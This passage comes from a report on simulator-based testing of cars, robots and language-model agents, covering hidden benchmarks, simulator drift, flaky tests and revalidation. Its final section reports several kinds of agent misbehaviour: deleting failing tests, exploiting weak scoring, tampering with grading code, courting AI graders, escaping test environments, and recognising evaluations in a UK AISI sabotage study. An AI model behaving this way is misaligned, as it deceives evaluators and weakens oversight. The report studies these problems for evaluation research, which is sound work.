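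Open access is also unequal, because a company with its own computing centre can run a published simulator far more often than an independent team can. The 2025 BEHAVIOR winners spent about $13,000, of which a sponsor provided $10,000, and rented up to 20 graphics processors to evaluate their system in under two days. They entered again in 2026, still as an independent team, and Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that no other independent team reached the top ten. A shared server with the same submission limit for everyone reduces the advantage of having more computing power, and HomeRobot's server and robot also let teams without a robot take part.

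Most of these drawbacks come from hiding the whole test for a long time. An open simulator with hidden scenarios that change each round, as described earlier, avoids many of them. The evidence for large benefits is mixed, but this limited secrecy has few enough drawbacks to be justified for a release decision.

### Incentives in a simulated market

A hidden test can also reward something different from what its public description suggests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explores this with a computer model of the AI industry, in which six AI companies, their funders, a regulator, the media and 51 groups of customers interact over 40 monthly rounds. The companies invest in six abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, guided partly by their scores on 13 benchmarks. Each benchmark measures a weighted mix of those abilities.

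Dave and colleagues compared fully public benchmarks with fully private ones, and measured how far each score differed from customer satisfaction. In runs where language models made the main decisions, the difference shrank on ten benchmarks and grew on three. The private versions used somewhat different weights from the public ones, which changed a company's score by

Δ = Σ_i c_i (w_i^hidden − w_i^public)

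Here c_i is the company's level of ability i, and w_i is that ability's weight in the benchmark. Suppose a company scores 80 in reasoning and 50 in knowledge. On a medical benchmark that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, it scores 60.5. If the hidden version weights them equally, the company scores 65, although its product is no better for doctors.

When Dave and colleagues made the benchmarks private without changing the weights, the consistent pattern disappeared. In runs that used fixed rules instead of language models, more than 90% of the effect came from the changed scoring rather than from companies developing different abilities. In this model, making benchmarks private did little to redirect investment.

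The researchers chose the weights and customer needs themselves and describe the model as a way to generate hypotheses, so none of this is evidence about real companies. In practice, the model gives a reason to check that the mix of hidden scenarios matches the published description. For example, a driving test described as mostly urban, but with many hidden motorway scenarios, would favour a company that was good on motorways.

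### An experiment on access

None of the contests above assigned access at random, so differences between entrants or tests could explain their results. A better experiment would give every team the same small car, budget and practice simulator, then randomly assign teams different levels of access to a second simulator used for scoring. One group would get the second simulator's code and unlimited runs, another would get ten scores in total, and the last would get no results until the end.

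The organisers would then test every finished controller on the judging scenarios, on fresh scenarios in the same simulator, and on a real track. A drop in performance from the first test to the second would indicate overfitting to the judging scenarios, provided the two sets of scenarios were equally difficult. A further drop on the track would measure the reality gap, and if that drop were largest in the open group, it would suggest that those teams had exploited the simulator's physics.

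The results on the real track matter most. Suppose the open group scored 95% in the judging simulator and 80% on the track, while the closed group scored 82% and 75%. Restricting access would have brought the simulated scores closer to the track scores but made the cars worse. If the closed group had instead scored 85% on the track, restricting access would have made the simulated scores more accurate and the cars better.

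Such an experiment would need many teams. If real pass rates varied between teams with a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 10-point difference between two groups four times out of five would take about 36 teams in each. Three groups would need about 108 teams, but HomeRobot attracted 61. The gap between simulated and real scores may vary less between teams. If its standard deviation were 6 points, about seven teams per group would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in the gap.

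AI agents could replace some of the teams. Cole and colleagues have used agents in a randomised experiment with 1,440 runs, which compared one long attempt at a task with two shorter ones. Agents may exploit a simulator more or less than human engineers do, so the organisers would still need some human teams for comparison.

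## Third dispute: how long does a simulator's evidence stay valid?

When engineers compare a simulator with reality, the result applies to one version of the simulator, one version of the tested system and the world as it was at the time. All three keep changing. A team may show that its simulator predicts braking distances well, then within a year replace the tyre model, retrain the driving software and encounter snow for the first time.

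People disagree about how much of the old evidence stays valid after a simulator changes. Some want to repeat every comparison after each change, while others would repeat only those that the change could affect. They also disagree about whether to freeze a simulator so that results stay comparable, or keep updating it so that it stays relevant.

### Four causes of change

Simulator drift is a growing mismatch between a simulator and what it stands for. It can start in any of four ways:

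| What changes | Example | Evidence that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator gets an update | A new tyre model | Comparisons with reality that involve tyres |
| The world changes | Electric scooters become common | Claims about the traffic a car will meet |
| The tested system changes | Retrained software brakes later and harder | Comparisons made in situations that the old software got into |
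| A learned simulator gets retrained | Engineers add new driving logs | Possibly all of it |

Simulator updates are the easiest changes to notice because somebody has to install them. Changes in the real world are harder to notice because nobody announces them. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest monitoring data from the road for signs of change, but they warn that a shift in the data may not alter any test verdict, and that an overall measure may miss a small change that does.

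A new version of the tested system can make old evidence useless even if nothing else changes, because it may drive into situations that the old comparisons didn't cover.

Retraining a learned simulator is riskier than editing an ordinary one. Correcting a tyre formula doesn't change the pedestrian model, but retraining a neural network can change every number in it, and so all of its predictions. All 18 retrained copies in Singh's robot audit became more accurate, yet controllers trained in 13 of them failed to make the robot walk.

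### How a correction can make results worse

An update can improve a simulator in one condition and worsen it in another, often because two old errors had been cancelling each other out.

Suppose a real car takes 0.2 seconds to start braking and then slows at 7 metres per second squared. The simulator has a delay of 0.3 seconds, which is too long, and a deceleration of 7.8, which is too strong. Engineers had tuned it to match recordings made at 50 km/h, where the two errors cancel. An update then corrects the deceleration to 7 but leaves the delay alone. The stopping distances are:

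| Speed | Real car | Old simulator | Updated simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 16.6 m | 16.5 m | 17.9 m |
| 130 km/h | 100.4 m | 94.4 m | 104.0 m |

At 130 km/h, the update replaces a dangerous error of 6 metres with a cautious one of 3.6 metres. At 50 km/h, it makes an almost perfect prediction wrong by 1.4 metres. The new physics is better, but a team that tests only city driving would see a worse simulator.

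### The missing contact forces

Many researchers simulate robots with MuJoCo, the physics engine that Singh used to check the walking robot's controllers. In 2016 the software library Gym added a set of standard tasks built on MuJoCo. The Farama Foundation now maintains these tasks in Gym's successor, Gymnasium. In the task called Ant, a four-legged robot has to run forward. The early versions gave the controller 111 numbers at each step, 84 of which described contact forces on the robot's body. The score also included a small penalty for large contact forces.

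In June 2019 a user reported that these 84 numbers were always zero under MuJoCo 2.0, although the robot was touching the ground. In replies to the report, *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, others said that the two-legged Humanoid task had the same fault and that the scores had changed too. Nothing had crashed and the task was still called Ant-v2, so two papers could report results on "Ant-v2" that came from different tasks.

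One user asked whether anyone could still trust papers that used MuJoCo 2.0. Another replied that comparing their results with those from older versions was pointless, but that comparing two methods under the same version was as valid as before. The first user still worried that method X might beat method Y under one version and lose to it under the other.

A maintainer proposed keeping these tasks on the older MuJoCo, but the problem came back. The user JamesKCS (2022) reported in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* that 10 million random steps with MuJoCo 2.1 produced only zero contact forces. With MuJoCo 1.5, a million steps produced forces across the full permitted range of −1 to 1. JamesKCS had avoided the older version, believing it required a paid licence.

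The effect on the score was probably small. Under the default settings listed in the task's documentation (Farama Foundation, *Ant*), the penalty for contact forces can't exceed about 0.04 points per step, while the robot earns 1 point per step for staying healthy. But three-quarters of the controller's inputs no longer carried any information.

The maintainers dealt with the fault through numbered versions of the task:

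| Version of Ant | Contact forces |
|---|---|
| v2 and v3 | Always zero with newer versions of the software that connects Python to MuJoCo |
| v4 | Left out of the inputs and the score by default |
| v5 | Back in both by default |

Version 5 also fixed faults unrelated to the original one. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, one robot's left foot had about twice as much friction as its right, and some robots earned the reward for staying healthy even when they weren't.

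Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* describes which versions of its simulated robot tasks give comparable results. Training is identical in versions 2 and 3 when the settings are the same. Version 4 results are comparable with earlier ones for every robot except Ant and Humanoid. Version 5 changed most tasks again, but not the one with a running robot called Half Cheetah. The foundation recommends version 5 for new work and maintains version 4 for reproducing old results. Exact reproduction also requires the same release of the MuJoCo simulator, because different releases can do the same arithmetic in a different order and round differently.

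A version number helps only if maintainers raise it whenever behaviour changes. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* notes that the robot's body changed slightly in Gym 0.21.0 while the task stayed at versions 2 and 3, so results from before and after that release are not comparable. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* record that the maintainers of a maze task did raise the version, to 4, when they fixed a bug in one mode. The program had moved the goal before calculating the reward, so the robot always got zero, even when it reached the goal.

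Developers still find silent faults in simulators. MuJoCo's 2026 release notes list a fix for a function that had dropped certain tendons from robot models without warning.

A simple test could have caught the missing forces as soon as somebody installed MuJoCo 2.0. It would put the robot on the floor and check that at least one contact force is not zero.

### When the same test gives different results

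Engineers usually look for regressions by rerunning old tests after an update. This works best if the simulator gives the same result every time, but *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that several common simulators don't. A test that can pass on one run and fail on the next when nothing has changed is called flaky.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how often the same test both passes and fails when repeated. They combined two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG, with several driving systems to make five set-ups. For each set-up they generated 1,000 random tests, or 100 for the slowest, and ran every test ten times. Between 1% and 74% of tests switched between pass and fail, depending on the set-up and the requirement. The set-up with the most consistent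 results tested only lane-keeping on a road without other traffic.

In one example, a car narrowly avoids a bicycle in one run and hits it in another. In a second example, the car drives normally in one run, but in a repeat it veers off the road, crosses a car park and crashes into a building. Discarding such strange runs would not help with the bicycle example, because both of its runs look realistic.

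*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, reports that 96 of 220 CARLA scenarios (43.6%) gave varying results when each was run ten times. A scenario counted as flaky if the number of violations of any one type changed between runs, so not all 96 necessarily switched between pass and fail. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The two simulators ran different driving software and scenarios, so the gap can't be attributed to the simulators alone.

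The same simulated test can give different results depending on how busy the computer is. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, repeated CARLA scenarios and recorded the paths of cars and pedestrians. Some strayed up to 59 centimetres from their average path. The team considered deviations of up to 1 centimetre acceptable, and CARLA stayed within that limit only when the computer was at no more than 75% load and the run stopped at the first collision.

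CARLA runs on a game engine, which is designed for smooth play rather than repeatable results. The engine divides work among several processors, and the order in which they finish can vary. Many engines also adjust the length of each time step to the speed of the computer. Chance and colleagues argue that rounding errors alone do not explain why runs differ, because the same calculations in the same order produce the same errors every time.

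Flaky tests can also make a controller look better than it is. If a car passes a scenario 70% of the time and its developers rerun each failure up to twice, it will pass at least once in 97% of cases. Discarding flaky tests is not much better. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) describes removing flaky tests, which made up 1% to 5% of the total, from a dataset. Many such tests are probably close calls, in which a tiny difference determines whether the car crashes, and developers most need to know about these.

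It is better to run each test several times and report how often the car fails. Even then, a car that fails a scenario 10% of the time has a 35% chance of passing ten runs in a row. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that repetition also can't correct errors in the simulator's physics.

### A maintenance routine

A team can check a new release of its simulator as follows:

1. **Pin the versions.** Record the exact version of the simulator, physics engine, scenarios, scoring code and settings. Record the computer and its load too, since they can affect the results. Carmakers seeking EU approval already have to store the versions behind their evidence.
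2. **Keep reference scenarios with stored results.** These should include ordinary driving, close calls and simple physical checks, such as whether a standing robot feels the ground. Store the full path and timing of each run, because a car can still pass while stopping a metre later than it used to.
3. **Run the old and new simulators side by side.** Use one frozen controller, with the same scenarios, seeds and computer, so that only the simulator differs.
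4. **Set tolerances before looking at the differences.** Repeat the scenarios in the old simulator to find its normal spread. If a car's stopping point already varies by 5 centimetres, a shift of 3 centimetres means little. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking for flakiness with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per run.
5. **Investigate differences outside the tolerances.** Find the first moment at which the old and new runs diverge, and trace it to a change in the code.
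6. **Compare the new simulator with real logs again.** The earlier steps reveal that the simulator has changed, but not whether it has improved. Some of the logs should be ones that nobody used to tune it.
7. **Record the decision.** Write down who accepted or rejected the release, why, and which earlier claims still stand.
8. **Retire the old version.** Stop using it for new evidence, but archive a copy that still runs.

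In the braking example, the third step would show longer stopping distances at both speeds, but only the sixth would show that the new distances are closer to reality at 130 km/h and further from it at 50 km/h.

Software can do much of this automatically whenever someone changes the simulator. *Towards Continuous Simulation Credibility Assessment*, by Ahmann, Le and colleagues, proposes a system that records where each model came from and why engineers built it that way, then checks the evidence at three levels. The lowest level relies mainly on expert opinion and the highest on formal tests, and a simulation has to pass each level before the next. The required level depends on the simulation's influence and the possible harm, as in NASA's scheme, but also on how likely that harm is. These checks can confirm that a tyre model has a documented source, but someone still has to find out whether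 the source is right.

### Was it the simulator or the system?

Suppose a team installs new driving software and a new simulator in the same week, and the pass rate falls from 95% to 92%. The obvious suspect is the new software. To find out, the team should run both versions of the software in both versions of the simulator. The results might be:

| | Old simulator | New simulator |
|---|---|---|
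| Old software | 95% | 91% |
| New software | 96% | 92% |

The new software scores one percentage point higher than the old software in both simulators, so the change of simulator caused the drop in the pass rate. If the new software had scored 91% in the old simulator and 87% in the new one, the software change and the simulator change would both have lowered the pass rate.

Sometimes the software change and the simulator change interact. If the new software scored 96% in the old simulator but 80% in the new one, it might depend on a sensor that the new simulator models differently. In that case, either the software was exploiting an error in the old sensor model, or the new sensor model has a fault that affects only this software.

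The table also can't show whether a simulator fails more cars because it has a new bug or because it now detects real failures it used to miss. To find out, the team has to recreate some of the new failures with a real car. Looking for the same failures in other simulators, as Sorokin and colleagues do, is cheaper but gives weaker evidence.

When two runs of the same test differ, Osikowicz and colleagues look for the first difference. At each step, the simulator sends sensor data and the controller replies with a command. The simulator caused the divergence if the sensor data differs first, and the controller caused it if the commands differ after identical data. In CARLA, runs of all 220 scenarios diverged, nearly always within the first three sets of sensor data, which suggests that the way CARLA sets up a scenario is the main problem. The method can also compare two releases of a simulator,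 as long as repeated runs of the old release are nearly identical.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A small fall in the pass rate is hard to detect. Suppose the true pass rate drops from 95% to 93% after an update. The team wants an 80% chance of noticing, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If all the runs are independent, the number needed for each version is about

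n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The result is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004, or about 2,200 runs per version. One of Amini and colleagues' set-ups took 5.6 minutes per run, so the comparison would take a single computer 17 days. With only 500 runs per version, the team would detect the fall about one time in four.

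Running both versions on the same scenarios can reduce the number a lot. Some scenarios are easy and others hard, and with separate samples one version may simply get more of the hard ones. With paired runs, both versions face the same mix, and only scenarios whose verdict changes tell the team anything about the difference. If c is the share of scenarios whose verdict changes and d is the fall in the pass rate, the number of scenarios is about

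n = [1.96√c + 0.84√(c − d²)]² / d²

For the same fall of two points, this gives:

| Scenarios that newly fail | Scenarios that newly pass | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 390 |
| 3% | 1% | 780 |
| 5% | 3% | 1,570 |
| 6.7% | 4.7% | 2,200 |

The last row shows the case where the two verdicts on a scenario are unrelated, so pairing gains nothing. Flakiness brings a comparison closer to that case by randomly flipping verdicts in both directions, so a repeatable simulator saves a lot of computing.

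These figures assume that the scenarios are independent. Variants of one basic situation therefore provide less evidence, and running one scenario a thousand times provides no evidence about the others.

A team that tests every update will also get false alarms, about one for every 20 harmless updates. Slow declines are a bigger danger. If four updates each lower the pass rate by half a point, the team will probably miss all four drops, because detecting a fall from 95% to 94.5% takes about 31,000 independent runs per version. The accumulated loss is easier to notice if the team compares each release with both the previous one and the last one that engineers checked against reality.

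A pass rate can also stay the same while the failures get worse. If an update prevents three kerb scrapes but causes three collisions with pedestrians, the rate doesn't change, so someone has to look at each new failure.

### Revalidate everything or only what changed?

Revalidation means checking a simulator against real measurements again after a change. Full revalidation repeats every comparison, while targeted revalidation repeats only those that the change could plausibly affect.

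The main argument for the targeted approach is cost. Real tests need a car, a track and staff. If a team had to repeat all of them for every update, it would update its simulator less often and leave known errors uncorrected for longer. When an update only corrects how rain looks to the camera, repeating dry braking tests with the real car seems wasteful.

Supporters of full revalidation reply that engineers are bad at predicting what a change will affect. People who upgraded to MuJoCo 2.0 didn't expect it to blank out most of a robot's inputs. The parts of a simulator also interact. If a change to the camera model makes pedestrians visible slightly later, the car brakes later, which may push its tyres into a range where nobody has checked the tyre model.

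Lambertenghi and colleagues call for methods that identify which claims a change affects, and for records that link each claim to the measurements behind it, so that developers don't assume that all the old evidence still holds or that none of it does. They also propose an experiment to settle the dispute. Researchers would make controlled changes to a driving system, its simulator or its sensors, and then revalidate both fully and selectively. They would measure how much physical testing selective revalidation saved, and how many important disagreements between simulated and real verdicts it missed. Until someone runs this experiment, neither side has much evidence beyond individual cases.

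A sensible compromise is to rerun all the reference scenarios in simulation, which takes little effort, and repeat only some of the physical tests. The repeated physical tests should cover the claims the change obviously affects, any others whose simulated results shifted, and a random sample of the rest.

Suppose a simulator supports 40 claims and an update obviously affects eight of them. The team retests those eight, plus eight chosen at random from the other 32. If the update has also damaged eight of the 32 without obvious signs, the random sample has a 93% chance of including at least one of them. If it has damaged only two, the chance is 44%. Random checks usually reveal widespread damage but can easily miss an isolated fault, so full revalidation is still worth doing for a major new release or where a wrong verdict could kill someone.

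### Freeze the simulator or keep updating it?

Researchers often prefer a frozen simulator because it lets them compare a new method with one from five years ago. Companies benefit too, since a rising pass rate can't come from the simulator getting easier. But a frozen simulator keeps its bugs, and its traffic and vehicles become outdated. Developers also have more time to learn its quirks.

Updating a simulator keeps it closer to the real world, but scores from before and after the update are no longer directly comparable. Converting the old scores, such as by adding two points to each, rarely solves this because an update doesn't affect every controller equally. Removing wall-sliding from Habitat, for example, would mainly lower the scores of controllers that had learned to use it.

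Gymnasium offers the old and new versions of an environment together, each with its own number. This suits research, where rerunning an old method takes only computer time. A company can do something similar by running its current and previous controllers in both versions of its simulator for a few releases. When deciding what is safe to put on the road now, it should use the version that best matches the real car, even if that interrupts the trend line in its results.

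### Simulator lock-in

Some teams stay with an old simulator because switching is impractical. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) call this simulator lock-in. They work on Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik.

A robotics team spends a lot of effort measuring friction, delays and motor behaviour and tuning one simulator to match. Another simulator solves the physics differently, so the same settings may not work there. The tuned simulator becomes the team's "validation sim", and other tools come to depend on it. Morgenstein and colleagues think that supporting a second simulator then often becomes impractical, and that the limits of the first start to restrict what research the team can do.

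Apollo's validation simulator uses MuJoCo, but the team wanted to train in IsaacLab, which had better tools for reinforcement learning. Their workaround has three stages:

1. They trained a walking controller in IsaacLab on a simplified robot without joint friction, delays or limits on torque. At the same time, a second network learned to predict the robot's next pose.
2. They trained a new controller in the detailed MuJoCo simulator, where it earned reward for matching the poses that the second network predicted.
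3. They put the new controller on the real robot without further training.

The method carries over how the robot should move rather than which motor commands to send, so the two simulators don't need the same motor model. Researchers can therefore try a new training simulator without repeating the measurements on the robot.

The evidence comes from one walking task on one robot, with no success rates or comparison with ordinary training. The method also only partly reduces lock-in to one simulator. The final controller still trains in MuJoCo, so it can still exploit MuJoCo's errors, and the team still relies on MuJoCo to predict what the real robot will do. Using another simulator for those predictions would mean repeating the comparisons with the real robot.

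Lock-in also distorts the argument about freezing, because a team may say it is keeping its old simulator for comparability when the real reason is that the simulator is hard to replace. Switching later is easier if measurements of the robot are kept separate from any simulator's settings. A recording of how a joint responds to a command can help tune any simulator, but a friction value that engineers adjusted until MuJoCo matched the recording may be useful only in MuJoCo.

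### Wearing out the reference scenarios

Researchers can also overfit to a set of reference scenarios. The Farama Foundation notes that the robot models in its MuJoCo tasks date from about 2012 and aren't realistic, yet hundreds or even thousands of papers have used them. Researchers have had years to choose algorithms and settings that suit these particular robots, though much of the progress on these tasks is surely real, since some of the same methods also work elsewhere. Leading training methods can now solve even the hardest of the tasks, so the tasks can no longer show which method is best.

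The same thing happens inside a company as engineers fix each failure on its reference scenarios. A near-perfect pass rate then shows that old faults have not returned, but the company needs fresh scenarios to estimate how often the car would fail in new situations.

Old scenarios remain useful for checking the simulator, as long as the controller in those checks is frozen. But the simulator's developers can still overfit. If they adjust each release until it reproduces the same 50 recorded drives, the simulator will match those drives more and more closely even if it gets worse elsewhere. They can detect this by comparing each release with a few recent drives they have never used for tuning.

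## Fourth dispute: do these lessons hold for language-model agents?

Most of the evidence so far comes from cars and robots. A language-model agent uses a language model to choose an action, such as clicking a button, running a command or calling an online service, then reads the result and chooses again. Developers train and test these agents in simulators too. Some researchers think that agents overfit to their simulators much as robots do, and that the same remedies will work. Others think agents pose new problems, because an agent may be able to tamper with its own score or work out that it is being tested.

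### Simulators made of software

For office and web tasks, developers usually set up a working copy of an online shop, a forum or an office program on a virtual machine (a computer imitated in software). The agent gets a screenshot or the text of the page and responds with clicks and keystrokes. For example, if the task is to total a column of expenses, the scoring code opens the saved spreadsheet at the end and checks one cell. For programming tasks, the agent gets some files, a command line in a sandbox (a closed-off system) and a job such as repairing a program. The scoring code then runs tests on the program.

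A virtual machine can reproduce the software an agent uses but not the customers it talks to, so developers often have another language model play the customer. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, one model plays a customer who wants to change a flight, for example, and the agent talks to it while looking up and editing records in a database. Language models can also simulate tools by making up the replies that a search engine or a booking system would send. Developers use all of these environments for training as well as testing.

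Such a test often uses the real office program, so clicking "Save" does exactly what it would do on an employee's computer. Interconnects describes digital tasks like this as "sim=real". Developers don't have to model physical properties such as tyre friction, but they still have to invent what surrounds the program, including the files, the request, the other people, the network faults and the score.

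### The case that it is the old problem

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that people who build agents are reinventing what robotics already knows. They trace the performance gap, the difference between simulated and real scores, to four parts of the task:

| Part of the task | What differs for a robot | What differs for an agent | Remedy from robotics |
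|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy or badly calibrated sensors | Typos, other languages, poor speech transcripts | Randomise the inputs during training |
| Action | Motors that respond late or inexactly | Slow services, and tools with similar or identical names | Train with delays, and block invalid actions before they run |
| Result of an action | Wrong friction or mass | Timeouts and incomplete replies | Randomise the failures, or learn a correction that makes simulated results more realistic |
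| Reward | A score that omits part of the goal | A score that ignores cost and waiting time | Refine the score with some real data |

The main example is a change in the language of the request. A user might ask in Chinese for the weather in Beijing. The agent picks the right tool but enters the city's name in Chinese, and the call fails because the tool accepts only English. When requests changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%.

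All five models in the comparison made fewer errors in Igbo, a Nigerian language, than in Chinese or Hindi. Training data contains far less Igbo than Chinese, so poor understanding can't be the main cause. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation that the model understands the request but copies words from it into a slot that needs English.

Liu and colleagues did not test the remedies, but two of them also worked on *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which tested one. *AgentRobustBench* takes 199 tasks in which a model has to make the right tool call and repeats them with 22 kinds of disturbance. Each disturbance corresponds to a fault reported in real software or documented by researchers. In one fault, two servers offered tools with the same name and the agent's software froze.

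Across 21 models, typos and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Failed tool calls lowered it by about 30%, and misleading names and descriptions, such as a wrong tool labelled as the fast one, by about 40%. Larger models did not reliably do better. The 30% figure overstates the effect in ordinary use because the test made the first call fail every time.

The team then tried domain randomisation. They took an existing training recipe for a small, 3-billion-parameter model and replaced its roughly 4,000 clean examples with disturbed ones. They deliberately left failed tool calls out of the training to see whether the benefit would extend to them. The new model closed about 27% of the gap on failed calls, and its accuracy on undisturbed tasks stayed about the same (64.3%, against 63.8% for the original recipe).

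This is fair evidence that a robotics remedy can work on agents, though nearly three-quarters of that gap remained, and the tasks were single requests rather than long jobs. The results also suggest that the remedy can fail when a team randomises the wrong things. A team that randomised only typos and wording would have covered disturbances that had little effect on models and missed the change of language that more than doubled GPT-5's errors. Similarly, randomising friction in a simulator may not prepare a robot for a worn gear.

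### The case that it is different

A robot that has learned to exploit a simulator's false physics fails when it meets real physics, but a software agent's trick may keep working after release. For example, an agent that has to make a program pass its tests might delete the failing test. This works as well in a company's real files as in the sandbox, though the program is still broken. A more faithful simulator would not help, because the fault lies in the reward.

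The boat circling in its lagoon was also exploiting a bad score, as people who see an old problem can point out, but it could do so only by steering. An agent with a command line can read and change files, including the code that scores it. This is why some of the private evaluators described earlier run on separate machines or restore their scoring files before each test.

Scoring code can be weak even when the agent can't change it. τ-bench passes a retail task if the final database matches the correct one and the agent's replies contain the required text. An agent could meet the second condition by reciting every figure it can find. When the agent should refuse a request, the correct database is often the unchanged one, so an agent that does nothing meets the first condition. An agent trained on this score could find both shortcuts without seeing the code.

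Using a language model as the grader replaces these loopholes with others, since an agent can learn what the grader rates highly. The blogger thezvi reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and described the model as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user wants. This is one reviewer's judgement, not a measurement, but it is the behaviour one would expect from a model trained heavily against such graders.

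Containment also matters more for language-model agents. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that agents had got out of test environments and into other systems, Reuters reported in December. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the emissions test, but a language model may recognise a test without anyone intending it to, because its training data includes a great deal about how people test language models. If it then behaves better than usual, its score is weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment. Hiding the scenarios doesn't prevent this, because a model can recognise that a scenario is a test without having seen it before.

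The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, tried to find out what lets a model recognise a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. Their simulator builds on Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model (here Claude Sonnet 4.5) plays the user and makes up every tool's replies. The tools Petri invented were often suspiciously convenient, and their results obviously fake, so the team studied the messages that a real programming assistant, Claude Code, sends to its server, and copied its tools and behaviour.

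A model might recognise a test from its environment, such as a fake-looking file listing, or from its task, such as a request to make another model less likely to report wrongdoing. To separate the two, the team collected three sets of transcripts:

| Transcripts | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's own staff using Claude Code | Ordinary | Real |
| The same tasks, summarised and run again in the simulator | Ordinary | Simulated |
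| Research tasks with a chance to sabotage | Sensitive | Simulated |

The first two sets differ mainly in the environment, and the last two mainly in the task. The team showed models pairs of transcripts and asked them which was more likely to come from a test.

When both tasks were ordinary, most models did worse than guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The copied tools had helped, since Sonnet 4.5 judged the original Petri's transcripts more test-like than the new version's in 74% of comparisons. But every model could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, often giving the high stakes as the reason.

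The team also counted how often models raised the possibility of a test without being asked. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it reasoned before answering. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but that result means little because the team couldn't read its reasoning. The simulator can rewind a conversation when the model becomes suspicious and try another approach, so counting only the final attempt gives lower figures than averaging over all attempts.

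There were no confirmed cases of sabotage. An automatic grader flagged a few, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage only when it is confident it won't be caught, and that this test would have missed such behavior.

Separating the two causes is useful because they call for different repairs. Better copies of tools and users can fix an unconvincing environment, which is the fidelity argument again. A suspicious task is harder to disguise. That may do no harm if the model will meet the same kind of task in real use, where it would look just as suspicious. But developers most want to test dangerous situations that rarely arise in real use, much as carmakers simulate events that their fleets have never recorded.

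These numbers are also going out of date quickly. The four models in the study date from 2025, and Souly and colleagues expect more capable models to recognise tests more easily. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. A simulator that Sonnet 4.5 did not recognise as a test therefore needs checking again with each new model.

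Recognising a test is different from overfitting to it, because a model can recognise a test on the first run, before anyone has tuned anything. But the two can combine if training in simulators rewards a model for behaviour that it then shows only in environments that look like simulators.

### Simulated customers are too easy to please

Researchers can measure the realism of a simulated user directly by replacing it with a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. They also used 31 language models, one at a time, to simulate the customers, and kept the agent the same throughout.

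The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. The simulated customers made its job easier by giving all their details at once, staying polite and rarely complaining. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's.

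Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour erred in the other direction, making the agent do worse than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following instructions, not to realism. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, which agrees with a 2025 finding by Naous and colleagues that better assistants do not make better simulated users.

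The people also rated each conversation, and their ratings often contradicted τ-bench's scoring code. Of the conversations that the code failed, they rated 70.6% as successes, and of those it passed, they rated 33% as failures or only partial successes. Some of the disagreement may be due to people overlooking booking errors. But a developer who trains an agent on this score is not training it to satisfy customers.

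Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. This made the simulated success rate average 50%. With Americans the average was 45.2%, but the gap between real and simulated users was larger at some levels of difficulty. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans, and on tasks with a simulated rate of 60% it succeeded with only 39%.

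Part of that mismatch is probably chance. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task fails it five times in a row about 17% of the time, so picking tasks that had failed every run was bound to include some that were easier than they looked, a selection bias against the agent. This bias is less likely to explain the differences between groups of people, because they all did tasks from the same pool. Agents succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated users predicted results less accurately for the second group.

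The score also depends on which model simulates the user. With the same agent, the success rate on all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did, so a company could gain almost 9 points without changing its agent.

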